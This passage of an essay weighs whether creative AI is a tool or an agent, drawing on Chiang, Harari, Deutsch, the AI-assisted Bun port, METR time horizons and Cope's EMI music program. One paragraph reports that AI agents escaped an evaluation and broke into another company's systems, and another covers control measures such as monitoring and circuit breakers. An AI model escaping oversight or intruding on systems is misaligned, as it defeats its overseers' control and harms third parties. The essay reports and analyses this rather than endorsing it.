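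All this may be correct and still have no bearing on whether AI is a tool. The response rightly argues that slow adoption is a fact about institutions, and that an agent that spread slowly would still be an agent. The pace does affect how serious a threat is. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, an interview with Yascha Mounk in Persuasion, Narayanan says that retraining and other ordinary policies could not keep up with a change that took a year or two, but can work if it takes decades.

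Narayanan also describes how people stay in charge meanwhile. He divides most thinking work into deciding what to do, doing it, and delivering it, which includes checking the result and being accountable for it. In software, he says, AI now writes most of the code, but people still do most of the deciding and delivering. Mounk asks whether this only reflects the current stage of the technology, since a company designed around AI from the start might hand over deciding and delivering too. Narayanan agrees that this is a key point of disagreement with his critics. Nobody can settle it by looking at today's companies, because most of them developed before these AI systems existed.

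To keep control without depending on the machine's good behaviour, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend audits, monitoring, circuit breakers that stop a system automatically, and giving each system only the access it needs. In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they add that many limits on an AI system's power should lie outside the system, where it cannot remove them by improving itself. Someone who holds the agent view could accept all these recommendations, perhaps with more urgency.

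But "can and should remain in control" combines a prescription with a factual claim that people can keep control. An incident in July 2026 cast doubt on the factual claim, when OpenAI's agents got out of an evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They maintain that known methods would have prevented the break-in. They also see support for their expectation that bad behaviour will become visible while it is still far from causing serious harm. If they are right, people could have kept control and didn't, which is not very reassuring about the future.

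### Ten thousand choices

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang is sceptical of creative machines because he sees art as the result of a great many choices. In *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art* (2024), an essay in The New Yorker, he estimates that someone who writes a ten-thousand-word story makes roughly ten thousand choices, while someone who types a hundred-word prompt makes about a hundred. The program has to fill in the rest. Chiang thinks it can either take something like the average of other writers' choices, which makes for bland work, or imitate a particular writer, which makes for derivative work.

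Chiang accepts that someone could make art with such a program. The film director Bennett Miller wrote detailed prompts for OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, produced more than a hundred thousand images and exhibited twenty of them. Chiang thinks Miller made enough choices for the results to count as art, but he doubts that companies want to serve people who work this way, because they sell their programs on the promise that users will get a lot from very little input. He therefore sees a generative model more as a rather poor tool for artists than as a rival artist.

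Matteo Wong replied in The Atlantic that Chiang was judging the program as a would-be artist, when artists can use it as a medium and exercise their own judgment in how they use it. Miller's exhibition supports both views. Counting choices is also a crude way to measure art. John Cage tossed coins to determine the notes of *Music of Changes*, yet hardly anyone credits the coins as the composer. His reason for using coins seems to matter more than how many notes he chose.

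The blind comparisons of literary prose partly support Chiang, since trained readers preferred the machines' writing only after the machines were fine-tuned on a single author's works. That writing was derivative by design, but readers evidently did not find it bland, which suggests that writing can be derivative without being bad.

Cao (2026), in the preprint *What Makes Creation Human?*, argues that authorship depends on whether a person's reasons can develop as the work goes on, whether the person reflects on them, whether they change what happens next, and whether the person can reject the program's direction and take another. If a user asks for a cat in boots and gets a picture of one, the program has done what the user asked, but its default style has settled almost everything about the picture. Even a user who generates fifty more and picks the best may only be choosing among options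 the program offered. Someone who cannot draw but has something definite to show can meet Cao's standard and leave all the drawing to the machine.

This is a better standard than Chiang's count, because it explains why Cage is the composer and the person with the cat is barely an illustrator. But it is much harder to apply, because a finished picture shows little of the reasons behind it, and people are good at inventing reasons afterwards for choices they made on a whim.

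### A machine that decides

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues for the agent view in his book *Nexus* (2024) and in several articles. He holds that AI is the first technology that can make decisions and create new ideas by itself. A printing press can copy a pamphlet, but it cannot write one or decide which pamphlet to print. A bomb cannot choose its target or invent a better bomb. Harari concludes that AI is an agent and not a tool because it can both decide and invent.

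One of Harari's examples is the spread of hatred against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Myanmar, on Facebook in 2016 and 2017. People wrote the hateful posts, and people at the company set its recommendation algorithms to increase the time users spent on the site. But according to Harari, nobody told the algorithms to do this by promoting hatred, and he counts that as their own decision.

He thinks this matters so much because large societies rest on shared stories. Money, nations, laws and gods have power because words and images have led many strangers to believe in them. Until now, every such story began in a human mind, even if a machine then spread it. A machine that can compose these stories could therefore change the basis of a society without a body, an army or consciousness.

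Joshua Joseph, chief AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, says in Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says* that some AI agents are better understood as entities than as tools, and that many of them will act with no one controlling them or accountable for them. He compares living with them to domesticating animals. Much of this is a forecast, however, and most agents in use today have an owner who pays for the computing.

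Harari's case depends heavily on the word "decide". In a sense, a bank's scoring formula decides who gets a loan, but nobody thinks it is an agent. Farrell and Shalizi point out that people have long talked about bureaucracies, nations and markets as if these had intentions. One can describe what happened in Myanmar entirely in terms of people at a company who chose a goal and did not watch the results closely enough. To show a difference in kind, Harari needs a sense of "decide" that applies to a language model but not to the formula.

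There is probably a difference between a formula and an agent. A formula picks from outcomes that its designer wrote down, whereas an agent can find a means that nobody had listed. This difference is important, but it comes in degrees. The program that produced Karl Sims's toppling creatures had already found such a means, and nobody feared them.

The half of the argument about stories has a larger gap, because composing a story does not make a society believe it. Most stories gain no believers. People trust money partly because courts enforce debts in it and governments collect taxes in it, and a machine would not gain that power by writing a better account of money. Harari's danger requires institutions or large audiences to adopt what machines write, which may well happen but is a separate premise.

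### Creativity as the mark of a person

The physicist David Deutsch argued in *Creative Blocks* (2012), an essay in the magazine Aeon, that a truly creative machine would be a person. He reasoned that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can simulate any physical process, including those in the brain, so some possible program has all the abilities of a human mind. Deutsch thinks the ability to create new explanations sets this mind apart. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that people do this by guessing and then criticising their guesses, not by extrapolating from past experience. Since nobody understands how the guessing works, he concluded that nobody could yet program it.

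If this ability is what makes someone a person, it makes no moral difference whether a brain or a computer runs it, and an owner who treated such a program like other software would be keeping a slave. On this view, no tool can be creative in the full sense, because anything that was would be a person and not ours to use. Deutsch does not think that machine persons would be especially dangerous. He expects them to have good and bad ideas, as people always have, and the contest between those ideas to go on as before.

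Since 2012, developers have trained models to do things that nobody knew how to program, without any theory of how the models would do them, so a lack of understanding was less of an obstacle than Deutsch supposed. It is less clear whether any of these things is creative in his sense. Deutsch could say, for instance, that the unit distance result is a new construction within known mathematics rather than a new explanation. He also rejects purely behavioural tests for this ability, which protects his view from apparent counterexamples but makes it difficult to check.

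One could also accept that a machine is creative but deny that it is a person, because a person must be able to suffer or care how things turn out. Pearson and colleagues' account of creative ability is compatible with this view, since it does not require consciousness. How much a machine can invent would then be a separate question from whether anyone can wrong it. Deutsch links the two questions by defining a person as a maker of explanations, but it is far from obvious that a being with no experiences would have a claim to freedom merely because it could explain physics.

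### Five questions to ask of a tool

These writers focus on different questions: Chiang on who makes the choices in a work, Narayanan and Kapoor on who stays in control, and Deutsch on what could have ideas of its own. A person using a hammer sets the goal, chooses the means, can foresee the result, can stop the work, and answers for it. To decide whether a machine that creates is also a tool, it helps to ask who does each of these things when the machine is used.

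An ordinary image editor is almost the same. The user decides to brighten a photograph, picks the setting, knows roughly how the result will look, and can undo it. If a newspaper prints the picture and it misleads people, the user or the newspaper has to explain. The programmer who wrote the brightness formula also made some choices, but the formula works the same way every time, and the user can learn what it does.

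Suppose a writer types one line asking a language model for a story about a lighthouse keeper. The program determines the plot, the names, the tone and every sentence. She cannot foresee much of the result, because the same line would probably produce a different story tomorrow. She can easily stop the program by closing the window, though, and if she publishes the story and it libels a real lighthouse keeper, she will probably have to answer for it. The program is therefore like a hammer in how easily she can stop it and in who answers for the result, but unlike one in how little she controls the means or foresees the outcome. Her control over the goal falls somewhere in between, since she set it but specified very little.

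Holding users of AI responsible for the story can also be unfair. Cao cites work suggesting that they readily get the blame for a bad result but find it hard to get full credit for a good one. Cao also describes an experiment in which people who heard an AI system described as an agent shifted some of the credit and responsibility from the artist to the technology's developer. Calling a machine an agent can thus change whom people hold responsible, even if the machine is the same.

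### Half a million lines in eleven days

The answers are different for a much larger job, the rewriting of Bun. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the main language of the web, outside a browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had built it in Zig, a programming language in which the programmer is largely responsible for freeing each piece of memory at the right moment. Mistakes in doing this had steadily caused crashes and leaks. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many of those mistakes. But Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner thought a small team would need a full year to rewrite it.

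*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used Anthropic's Claude to translate Bun from Zig to Rust in 11 days. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, and he used a model it had not yet released, so he has some interest in making the project look good. He made the main decisions himself, which were to translate all the code at once and to keep its structure so that his team could still maintain it. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to turn typical Zig patterns into Rust, and had Claude write the conclusions down as a guide. He then tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448.

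At one point, 64 copies of Claude were working at the same time. One copy wrote each piece of code, and at least two others reviewed it under instructions to assume it was wrong. The reviewers caught some serious bugs in code that the compiler had accepted. The first attempt at the full set of files went wrong within about two minutes because the copies kept running commands that disturbed one another's unfinished work. Sumner had Claude change the instructions to forbid those commands, and the work resumed. Throughout, he corrected the process rather than individual lines of code.

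Sumner set a precise goal, since the new version of Bun had to pass an existing set of tests with a million separate checks. He chose the strategy, while the models chose how to write each line and proposed how long each piece of data should stay in memory. He knew what the finished program should do but could foresee little about how the attempt would go, and at first he didn't expect it to work. Nobody could have carefully read more than a million new lines. Sumner could stop the process at any time, and he spent most of the 11 days watching the output and intervening. He, his team and their employer are responsible for the result.

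Stopping becomes harder after release. By 19 July, Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, had found signs that the Rust version was running on millions of devices. A company can still replace a faulty version on all of them, but the fault may have caused damage by then.

Sumner writes that the copy of Claude that produced some code wants it accepted, so another copy should review it. This describes Claude as an agent, which is odd because he uses it as a tool on most of the five questions. But this need not be a contradiction, since an engineer can plan around a machine's tendencies, and call them wants for short, without having a view about whether the machine really wants anything.

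The port took 11 days and the lighthouse story a few seconds, yet Sumner had far more control over the result than the person who typed one line. This is partly because a port is hardly a creative task, since the new program is meant to do what the old one did. But Sumner had also put years of judgment into Bun and its tests. The same kind of model can be much closer to a tool for one person than for another.

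Asking who is responsible for the result is the least useful way to tell tools from agents. Owners are responsible for their dogs, and employers for much of what their staff do, but neither dogs nor staff are tools. A court can always hold somebody responsible. This may matter more than anything else to someone a machine has harmed, but it reveals little about the machine.

### How long can a machine work alone?

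The research organisation METR has tried to measure how much of the work of reaching a goal people can leave to a machine. It records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI agents attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model has an even chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a horizon of about three and a half minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By May 2026, METR had estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

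A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its current set has too few tasks of that length. It also warns that a 16-hour horizon does not mean a model can run unattended for 16 hours, or do everything a person can do in that time. The tasks are self-contained and have a clear measure of success, but much real work has neither feature. The model also fails half the time on tasks at its horizon, which most employers would consider a poor record.

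Even with generous allowances for all this, the trend is steep. People can leave an agent to work for longer before they check on it, which gives it more chances to do something they did not foresee. The trend has no direct bearing on who sets the goal. People can also use agents to complete jobs longer than the measured horizon. Sumner estimated that the Bun port would have taken a team a year, far longer than anything METR has measured. He split the job into thousands of small pieces and checked each one, so the port is not evidence that any model could have done a year's work alone.

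### Print and paperwork were tools too

A system could count as a tool on all five questions and still do enormous harm. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* is sceptical of predictions of doom and claims no expertise in AI, but it warns that software need not be autonomous "to do terrible damage". Governments and criminals can set the goals themselves.

A tool can also cause harm when nobody misuses it on purpose. Farrell and colleagues recall that advances in printing in the 18th century helped bring about both the Enlightenment and the French Revolution. Each printer knew what he was printing, could stop his press, and had to answer for his work if the authorities objected. By the five questions, a press is as clearly a tool as a hammer, but no printer could have foreseen or stopped the combined effect of all the presses. The questions work for one person's use of a machine but can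 miss the effects of millions of uses. Similarly, Narayanan and Kapoor argue in AI as Normal Technology that the social effects of cars and social media came from how people and the technology interacted, and that nobody could have predicted them from the technology alone.

Bureaucracies have done more harm than printing presses. Farrell and Shalizi describe how provincial statistics in Maoist China exaggerated the harvests, the central authorities took crops based on those figures, and over 30 million people starved to death. The statistics had no will of their own, but they were deadly because officials acted on them and they didn't show how much had actually been harvested.

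They give a milder example from 19th-century Chicago, where traders sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers no longer had to inspect every load. Everyone who traded honestly gained something. But grain elevator owners profited at the farmers' expense by mixing good grain with poor until the blend just qualified for a better grade. The farmers felt cheated but had trouble explaining how, because the grading looked like a technical matter. Farrell and Shalizi expect people disadvantaged by AI systems to have the same difficulty, perhaps a worse one, because even specialists often cannot identify what a language model has left out.

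Societies eventually gained some control over the older technologies. They developed editing, libel law and peer review for print, and deposit insurance for banking. As Farrell and colleagues point out, people had to campaign for these protections and keep revising them, and some never worked very well.

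## Do creative machines lower the standing of human beings?

A machine could lower people's standing even if it took nobody's job and did only what its owner wanted, because standing depends on what people think of one another and of themselves. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has described this loss from his own experience. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, he predicted that composing programs would produce no new kinds of beauty for a long time. He found it grotesque to suggest that people might soon buy a cheap desktop box that composed what Chopin or Bach would have written had they lived longer. According to *Can Computers Compose?*, a UC Santa Cruz press release for a 1996 debate, he speculated in the early 1980s that a program that wrote deep and original music, or became world chess champion, would need full human intelligence and even consciousness.

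In 1995 Hofstadter came across a mazurka, a piano piece based on a Polish dance, in the style of Chopin. EMI (Experiments in Musical Intelligence), a program by the composer David Cope, had written it. Hofstadter had revered Chopin all his life and was certain that nobody could fool him, so he played the piece through several times on his piano. He writes in *Sounds Like Bach* that it seemed to express something, and that he was shaken to find this in the output of a program that had never heard a note or felt an emotion. In 1997 a chess program beat the world champion, and hardly anyone thought it was conscious.

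### How EMI composed

Pacific Standard's *Triumph of the Cyborg Composer* reports that Cope turned to computers because he could not write an opera and had already spent the commission money. He wanted a program that would compose in his own style, found this too hard, and tried Bach's chorales (hymns for four voices) instead. The first version followed rules Cope had programmed, and its chorales were correct but lifeless, about as good as a mediocre second-year student's. Cope realised that Bach sometimes broke the rules, which the program never did. He spent months entering 300 of Bach's chorales into a database, note by note, and had the program build new chorales out of pieces of the old ones.

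Hofstadter sums up the method as chopping up the originals and reassembling the fragments under two constraints. Each voice has to move from one fragment to the next much as it does in the originals, so that the joins sound natural. Each fragment also has to go roughly where similar fragments appeared in the originals, so that a closing phrase doesn't turn up in the middle. He compares this to a jigsaw puzzle, where the shapes have to fit and the picture has to make sense. The two constraints are powerful together, though either alone would probably achieve little.

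The early results still lacked direction, so Cope sorted chords, phrases and whole sections by their function in the piece, such as stating, preparing for, extending or answering an idea. The program also looked for features characteristic of one composer, which Cope called signatures, and preserved them in the new piece. A person chose the source works and made sure they were similar in tempo, range and orchestration. After this preparation, EMI was very fast. Pacific Standard reports that Cope clicked a button one afternoon and went out for a sandwich, and that the program produced 5,000 chorales.

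Cope devised EMI's musical categories himself, whereas a modern generative model gets whatever categories it has from training. This made EMI much easier to understand than today's models, which was part of what troubled Hofstadter. The program's basic principles did not strike him as new or even very promising, and he says he would have paid them little attention if he had not heard the music.

### What audiences could hear

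When Hofstadter lectured on EMI, he usually had the audience listen to a few short two-voice pieces. He told them that at least one was by Bach and at least one by EMI, and asked them to vote. About two thirds usually picked the real Bach, but the third who got it wrong often included some of the more sophisticated listeners.

A score of two thirds is compatible with most of the audience guessing. Suppose that people choose between two pieces, that a fraction *k* of them can recognise Bach, and that the rest guess. The share of correct votes is then *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, which is two thirds when only one listener in three can recognise Bach.

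Other audiences did worse at telling EMI's music from a human's. In a test organised by Hofstadter, the pianist Winifred Kerner played one piece by Bach, one by EMI and one in Bach's style by the composer Steve Larson. The Computer History Museum recounts that the audience took EMI's piece for the Bach and Larson's for the computer's. Larson said he found it very disconcerting that a program could dupe people. In an event that Metanexus' *Is Music Dead?* dates to 1999, Hofstadter presented one mazurka by Chopin and one by EMI at the Eastman School of Music in Rochester, New York. Nearly all the composition and theory faculty thought EMI's was the real Chopin. Kala Pierson, a student who made the same mistake, described a collective gasp followed by "delighted horror".

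These were demonstrations at lectures, and the outcome depends heavily on which pieces the lecturer plays, with thousands by EMI to choose from. The Eastman vote is also too lopsided to show that the two mazurkas were indistinguishable, since faculty who couldn't tell them apart would have split about evenly. They must have heard some difference and misread it, perhaps because EMI's mazurka had more of Chopin's familiar gestures than the real one. Hofstadter himself wonders how far listeners who say "this sounds like Chopin" are responding only to the shallower trademarks of his style.

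A vote on who wrote a piece also can't show whether the piece moved anyone, whether it would still be worth hearing the twentieth time, or whether the program could write in a new style. A good pianist adds a lot of expression to the notes. For EMI's first album Cope had to use a Disklavier, a mechanical player piano, and the main complaint in the first three reviews was that the playing was stiff. Hofstadter first met the mazurka by playing it himself, so some of the feeling he found in it may have been his own. The pianist's expression can't explain the vote in Larson's case, since Kerner played everything, but it matters for the claim that EMI's notes are expressive.

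### Three causes for pessimism

Hofstadter had long been comfortable believing that people are, in some sense, machines. But it troubled him that a mechanism thousands or millions of times simpler than a brain might produce the music he had always taken as a direct message from one soul to another. In his gloomier moods he saw three causes for pessimism: Chopin, music, or the human mind might be much shallower than he had thought, and the last would be "the ultimate affront to human dignity".

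Hofstadter's reasoning starts from the belief, stated in *Musical Pattern Versus Musical Meaning*, that musical meaning seems to derive largely from the emotions of the person who first thought of the notes. If so, music should move people deeply only when someone with a deep inner life has written it. EMI's music moved him, and EMI has no inner life, so the belief must be false. He also needs the premise that if something simple can produce a certain kind of music, producing it never took much depth. Applied to the mazurkas, this premise implies that Chopin was shallower than Hofstadter had thought. If EMI can do the same for every great composer, music is shallower too, and if composing is among the deepest things people do, so is the human mind.

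The evidence about Chopin is weaker than it looks. Hofstadter, in *The Surprising Prowess of an Automated Music Composer*, says he might not have accepted EMI's mazurka as a newly discovered work by Chopin, but would easily have believed that a graduate student who loved Chopin had written it. Students often imitate great composers, and nobody thinks less of the composers for it. The mazurka does suggest that a piece as good as a student's imitation can be composed without anyone feeling anything in the process. EMI went on to produce sonatas and symphonies, and Hofstadter thought its output was becoming more impressive, so the comparison with a student may not hold for all of its later work.

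The further premise is also false as it stands. An easy way of making something does not show that people who made it the hard way were doing something easy. A camera produces a likeness in an instant, but that is no evidence about how closely Holbein looked at faces. When only people could write moving mazurkas, a moving mazurka was good evidence that its composer had feelings, and EMI made it weaker evidence. Hofstadter partly recognises this. He writes that he could no longer have faith that the music could only have come from a deep human source, and that Chopin might have been merely a very fluent artisan. His argument supports only that possibility, and to show that Chopin was such an artisan he would need evidence about Chopin.

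Cope rejects the starting belief because he thinks the notes on the page trigger feelings in listeners, who then wrongly assume that the feelings are in the music. If he is right, composing may take less than Hofstadter thought, but being moved by a mazurka still takes a human brain, or something like one. The human mind would then be as deep as ever, though some of the depth credited to the composer would belong to the audience.

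The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson would not have seen EMI as a threat. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing quotes him as refusing to agree that a machine equals a brain until one wrote a sonnet or a concerto because of emotions it felt. EMI felt nothing, so by that standard it was no rival to anybody. But Hofstadter was horrified that it could compose without feeling.

### Chopin's fragments and Cope's shovel

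One might reply that the depth was in the music that Cope fed into the program. On this view, EMI's mazurka moved Hofstadter because it reused pieces of moving passages that Chopin had written. Hofstadter considered this himself, and told The New York Times that his only comfort was that EMI depends on imitating earlier composers and does not generate a style of its own, though he did not find this very comforting. If music is mostly made of what jazz players call riffs, and the riffs keep their effect when a program shuffles them, then the whole piece matters less than he had believed, and the reply defends Chopin's reputation more than that of music in general.

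Cope thinks that human composers work in the same way. In his view nobody is original, everybody copies, and the skill lies in how large a fragment one takes and how elegantly one joins the pieces. He has traced ideas in famous works back to earlier composers. Copying probably explains a lot of music, including a lot of great music, but it can't explain all of it. Styles change, and a program that could only rearrange its sources could hardly have produced Chopin's music from the music written before he was born. Somebody had to add something new, and EMI, at least when it was imitating one composer, did its work after that composer had already done so.

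Cope's opera poses some difficulty for the reply that the quality of EMI's output comes entirely from its input. Cope, who did not claim to be Chopin's equal, fed EMI his own works, and the resulting score got the best reviews of his life. But EMI had also revealed patterns in his music that he had never noticed, and he changed his style in response, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement was his.

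The same reply applies to today's models, which are trained on a vast amount of human culture. It is perhaps more comforting for them because the training data includes nearly everyone's culture, but it gets weaker as models find things that were not in that data, such as the construction for the unit distance problem.

Cope defended EMI as a tool. He told Pacific Standard that computers are an extension of himself and "nothing but wonderfully organized shovels", and that nobody credits a shovel with digging a hole. Given unlimited time, he could have written the 5,000 chorales by hand. This is a reasonable answer to who deserves the credit, but Hofstadter was upset by how little it took to produce the music, which is the same whether the credit goes to EMI or to Cope.

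Cope was also inconsistent about whether his programs were tools. He said that Emily Howell, the program he built after EMI, came up with musical ideas he would never have thought of, and that machines can in many ways be more creative than people. When the Computer History Museum asked him whether computers are creative, he answered "a million times yes" and said that creativity is simple, while consciousness and intelligence are hard. This is close to Hofstadter's second cause for pessimism, though Cope was cheerful about it. The two men largely agreed about what EMI could do, but Cope had never thought that human dignity depended on creativity being difficult.

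### When the listener finds out

The reception of Emily Howell also illustrates how people can react when they learn that a machine wrote something they liked. At a concert in Santa Cruz, the programme notes didn't mention that Emily Howell was a computer program. A chemistry professor in the audience called the piece one of the most moving experiences of his musical life. Six months later he went to a lecture by Cope about the program and heard a recording of the same concert. Cope recalls him saying that the music was pretty, but that he could tell "absolutely, immediately" that a computer had composed it, because it had no heart, soul or depth.

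Cope told the story from memory, and it supports his argument. The professor had also heard live players the first time and a recording the second. One professor's change of mind can't separate the effect of the label from the effect of the music. An experimenter could separate them by taking several pieces, some by people and some by a program, and telling a random half of the listeners that a person wrote each one and the other half that a program did. The difference between the two groups' ratings of the same piece would be the effect of the label, and the difference between ratings of human and machine pieces with the same label would be the effect of the music.

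Other anecdotes from Cope's career also suggest a strong effect. One critic panned a series of EMI performances two weeks before they took place. But some of the resistance had different causes. By 2004, well-known musicians were asking to perform EMI's works and then deciding that the works were not special enough, which Cope attributed to their quantity, since he had produced more than a thousand. A person who had written a thousand passable imitations of Mozart would probably have received the same response.

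Cope thinks people are prejudiced if they rate music lower because a computer composed it. They may sometimes be, but if music is partly a message, it is reasonable to value it differently after learning that nobody sent it. A birthday card from a friend means more than an identical card that a shop's computer sends to every customer. But the professor could not reasonably claim to have heard the difference, because he had not noticed it during the concert.

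If people generally value a work less when they believe a machine made it, they value human origin for itself, which is mildly good news for human standing. But this preference protects human standing only when people know a work's origin, and blind comparisons of recent work suggest that they often can't tell. A seller can avoid the lower valuation by not disclosing that a machine made the work. People can also mistake human work for a machine's, as an audience did when it dismissed Larson's own Bach imitation as the computer's.

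### Hofstadter in 2023

Hofstadter had been a severe critic of large language models, according to *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, but GPT-4 and similar systems changed his view. By 2023 something else terrified him, as he told Kim in *Doug Hofstadter*, an interview for the podcast Getting2Alpha. He said that the systems we have created might conceivably destroy us. Even if they didn't, they would render humanity "a very small phenomenon" beside something far more intelligent, which we would understand no better than cockroaches understand us. He thought about this practically every day, and it depressed him. Part of him expected it within five years, part within twenty, and part had no idea. He could imagine accepting such a change if it took hundreds of years.

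EMI had humiliated Hofstadter in the 1990s because it was so simple, whereas the newer systems frightened him because they might soon far surpass us. Some of his earlier worry remained. He was surprised that anything like deep thinking could come from a network whose signals travel in only one direction, and he wondered whether the human mind was less mysterious than he had imagined. But the two fears need different answers. Pointing to the human works in a model's training data partly restores Chopin's reputation, but it would be little comfort to anyone the model had far surpassed.

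Hofstadter's later fear was mostly a forecast. He said the systems of 2023 still made too many mistakes to count as more intelligent than people. He had just seen ChatGPT "prove" that every number of the form 3*n* + 1 is odd, which fails at *n* = 1, where the number is 4. Three years later, models were settling open problems in mathematics, which is roughly the direction he feared, though research agents still abandoned good ideas after small, bad tests. So far, machines have overtaken people in only some kinds of creative work. This is less dramatic than being surpassed in everything, but it gives people repeated occasions to feel diminished.

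### Lowering the bar for ourselves

In MIT Technology Review's *A philosopher argues that an AI can't be an artist* (2019), Sean Dorrance Kelly denies that machines could surpass us in the highest kind of creativity, which changes our standards of what is good. Schoenberg's dissonant music defied convention, and people came to value it because they could hear in it a vision of how the world should be. A program that altered its own rules could easily write music just as strange. But if we know that an algorithm produced the notes, Kelly argues, we can't accept them as anybody's vision of the human good. Go is different because its rules define winning, so a program can show us better moves without changing our standard for a good move.

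Kelly offers a dilemma about mathematics. If experts can understand a machine's proof, the machine has not massively surpassed them. If they can't, it isn't a proof, because to prove something is to prove it to someone. Neither half is quite convincing. Following a proof is much easier than finding one, so a machine could find thousands that experts could follow but would never have thought of, and that would surely count as surpassing them. A proof written in Lean can also establish a result even if nobody understands the proof. Kelly would answer that this reduces mathematics to a yes or a no. The mathematicians who found some of OpenAI's October manuscripts unreadable would probably sympathise, but knowing the correct answer to a famous question is still valuable.

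Kelly admits that his claim depends on the norms we adopt. People once attributed genius to lifeless totems, he says, and could do the same with computers. If machines then seemed vastly superior, he argues, it would be because we had "denigrated ourselves". This may be right as a defence of human creativity, but it does not show that human standing is safe. People give one another standing, so they lose it if they come to think less of themselves, even for poor reasons.

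Wefing (2024), in *The threat of AI*, an essay on the website of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, describes how creative machines could lower the standing of human beings. The philosopher Martin Heidegger thought that technology changes what things appear to be, so that a river with a hydroelectric dam comes to look like a source of power. Wefing thinks AI could change how creativity appears in the same way. Seeing a program compose suggests that composing is a kind of computation, and that feeling and intention merely accompany it in people. It then seems natural to compare human and machine work by the same measures, especially since buyers already judge both by cost, speed and how well they sell. People do worse in many of these comparisons and may lose confidence in their abilities. Difficulties that used to be a normal part of making something could start to look like personal defects.

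Wefing adds that the computational view could do this damage even if it were true, because it draws attention away from the main subject of human works, which is what it is like to be human. The essay includes no data on whether people's judgments have changed. Chess is a partial counterexample, since programs have beaten the best players for decades and people still admire human champions by human standards. But illustrators, unlike most chess players, have to compete with programs for customers.

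Hofstadter fits Wefing's description rather well. In *Sounds Like Bach* he listed things EMI knew nothing about, including tasting, struggling, hoping and loving. In the 2023 interview he switched to the measures on which computers do best. He compared himself with language models on knowledge and speed, and felt "extremely inferior". This time he listed human faults, such as forgetting, confusing things and contradicting ourselves, and said it almost felt as if we deserved to be eclipsed.

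### Wanting to be superior

Turing anticipated some of this feeling in 1950, when he described an objection to thinking machines that he named "Heads in the Sand". It holds that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that they can't. He said that people rarely express the objection so openly, but that it affects most of those who think about the matter. He wrote that we like to believe humans are superior to the rest of creation, and would prefer that they be necessarily superior, because then they could never lose their commanding position. He did not think the argument was substantial enough to need refuting. He wrote that consolation would be more appropriate, and suggested looking for it in the transmigration of souls.

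Turing was right that a dreadful consequence is no evidence that something is impossible. But it may be an excellent reason not to build something. The objection is a mistake only when people use it to decide what machines can do. Turing's joke also doesn't apply to Hofstadter, who began by admitting that EMI's music was good and thought it would be cowardly and dishonest to dismiss EMI as trivial.

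Turing also expected the feeling to be strongest in intellectual people, because they value thinking more than others do and are more inclined to base human superiority on it. Hofstadter's experience lecturing on EMI partly supports this. He was surprised that hardly anyone in his audiences seemed upset or threatened by the program, and even at Eastman, where the result embarrassed the experts, Pierson called it "a thing of beauty". These reactions are weak evidence that most people don't mind, since the audiences had heard a program that wrote classical pastiche and had little reason to fear for their own work. But the people who write about this loss are probably the ones who feel it most.

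A more direct reply to Hofstadter's sense of inferiority is that moral worth has never depended on being the best at anything. Turing remarked, in explaining his test, that we don't penalise a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. Most people have never composed music, and nearly all who have were worse at it than Chopin. If human worth came from creative excellence, almost nobody would have had much of it even before computers existed. We don't think that people with poor memories matter less than people with good ones, or that slow thinkers should be pushed aside for quick ones. A machine with a perfect memory doesn't change this. If the machine could suffer or care about its life, it might have moral worth too, but that would not reduce anyone else's.

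This answers the suggestion that people might deserve to be eclipsed, but it doesn't guarantee that people will treat one another accordingly. People often respect the talented more, and societies have treated whole groups badly after deciding they were less intelligent. Someone with that habit could easily extend it to humanity in general.

It also leaves out the pride people take in one another's work. Someone who can't play a note may be glad to belong to the species that produced the *St Matthew Passion*, and would perhaps be a little less glad if a program could quickly produce a dozen like it. Hofstadter felt this loss acutely, but it isn't inevitable. Cope had heard more artificial Bach than almost anyone, and he still listened to about four hours of music a day, was deeply moved by it, and said he didn't care who had written it.

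## Do people go on creating, and keep their skill, when machines can do it for them?

People may keep Cope's delight in listening to music but stop making it themselves. Skill and purpose are part of people's welfare even when nobody pays for them. An amateur violinist who practises every morning hears things in a string quartet that she missed ten years ago, and she has a reason to go to rehearsal every Thursday. She could lose these benefits if machines made practising seem pointless, or if she let a program do the difficult parts until she could no longer do them herself. The argument that machines could take away people's sense of purpose is still mostly philosophical, but researchers have begun to measure the effects on skill.

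### The learning behind a polished work

Amit Zoran, a researcher at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argued in the journal AI & Society in 2026 that generative models let people produce sophisticated works without the training they used to need. He calls this the decoupling thesis. As The Brighter Side of News' *The age of AI is forcing humanity to rethink what it means* explains, a painter who could produce a convincing landscape had usually learned to notice how colours, surfaces and light relate to one another, and a musician had learned to listen more closely. This learning also changed the person, which Zoran calls "artistic becoming". Someone can now produce a landscape without being changed in this way, so a polished work is no longer good evidence that its maker was.

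Zoran narrows his thesis by accepting that people make choices when they write prompts, select outputs and revise, and that a generated image can be the start of a demanding practice. He also accepts that a machine's picture can change the viewer. He suggests that artists use the time they save to engage more deeply with places, materials and other people. In one of his projects, participants smell and taste an essence made from a tree while a musician plays music that a generative model derived from recordings of the same tree. He says that nobody assessed whether this changed the participants.

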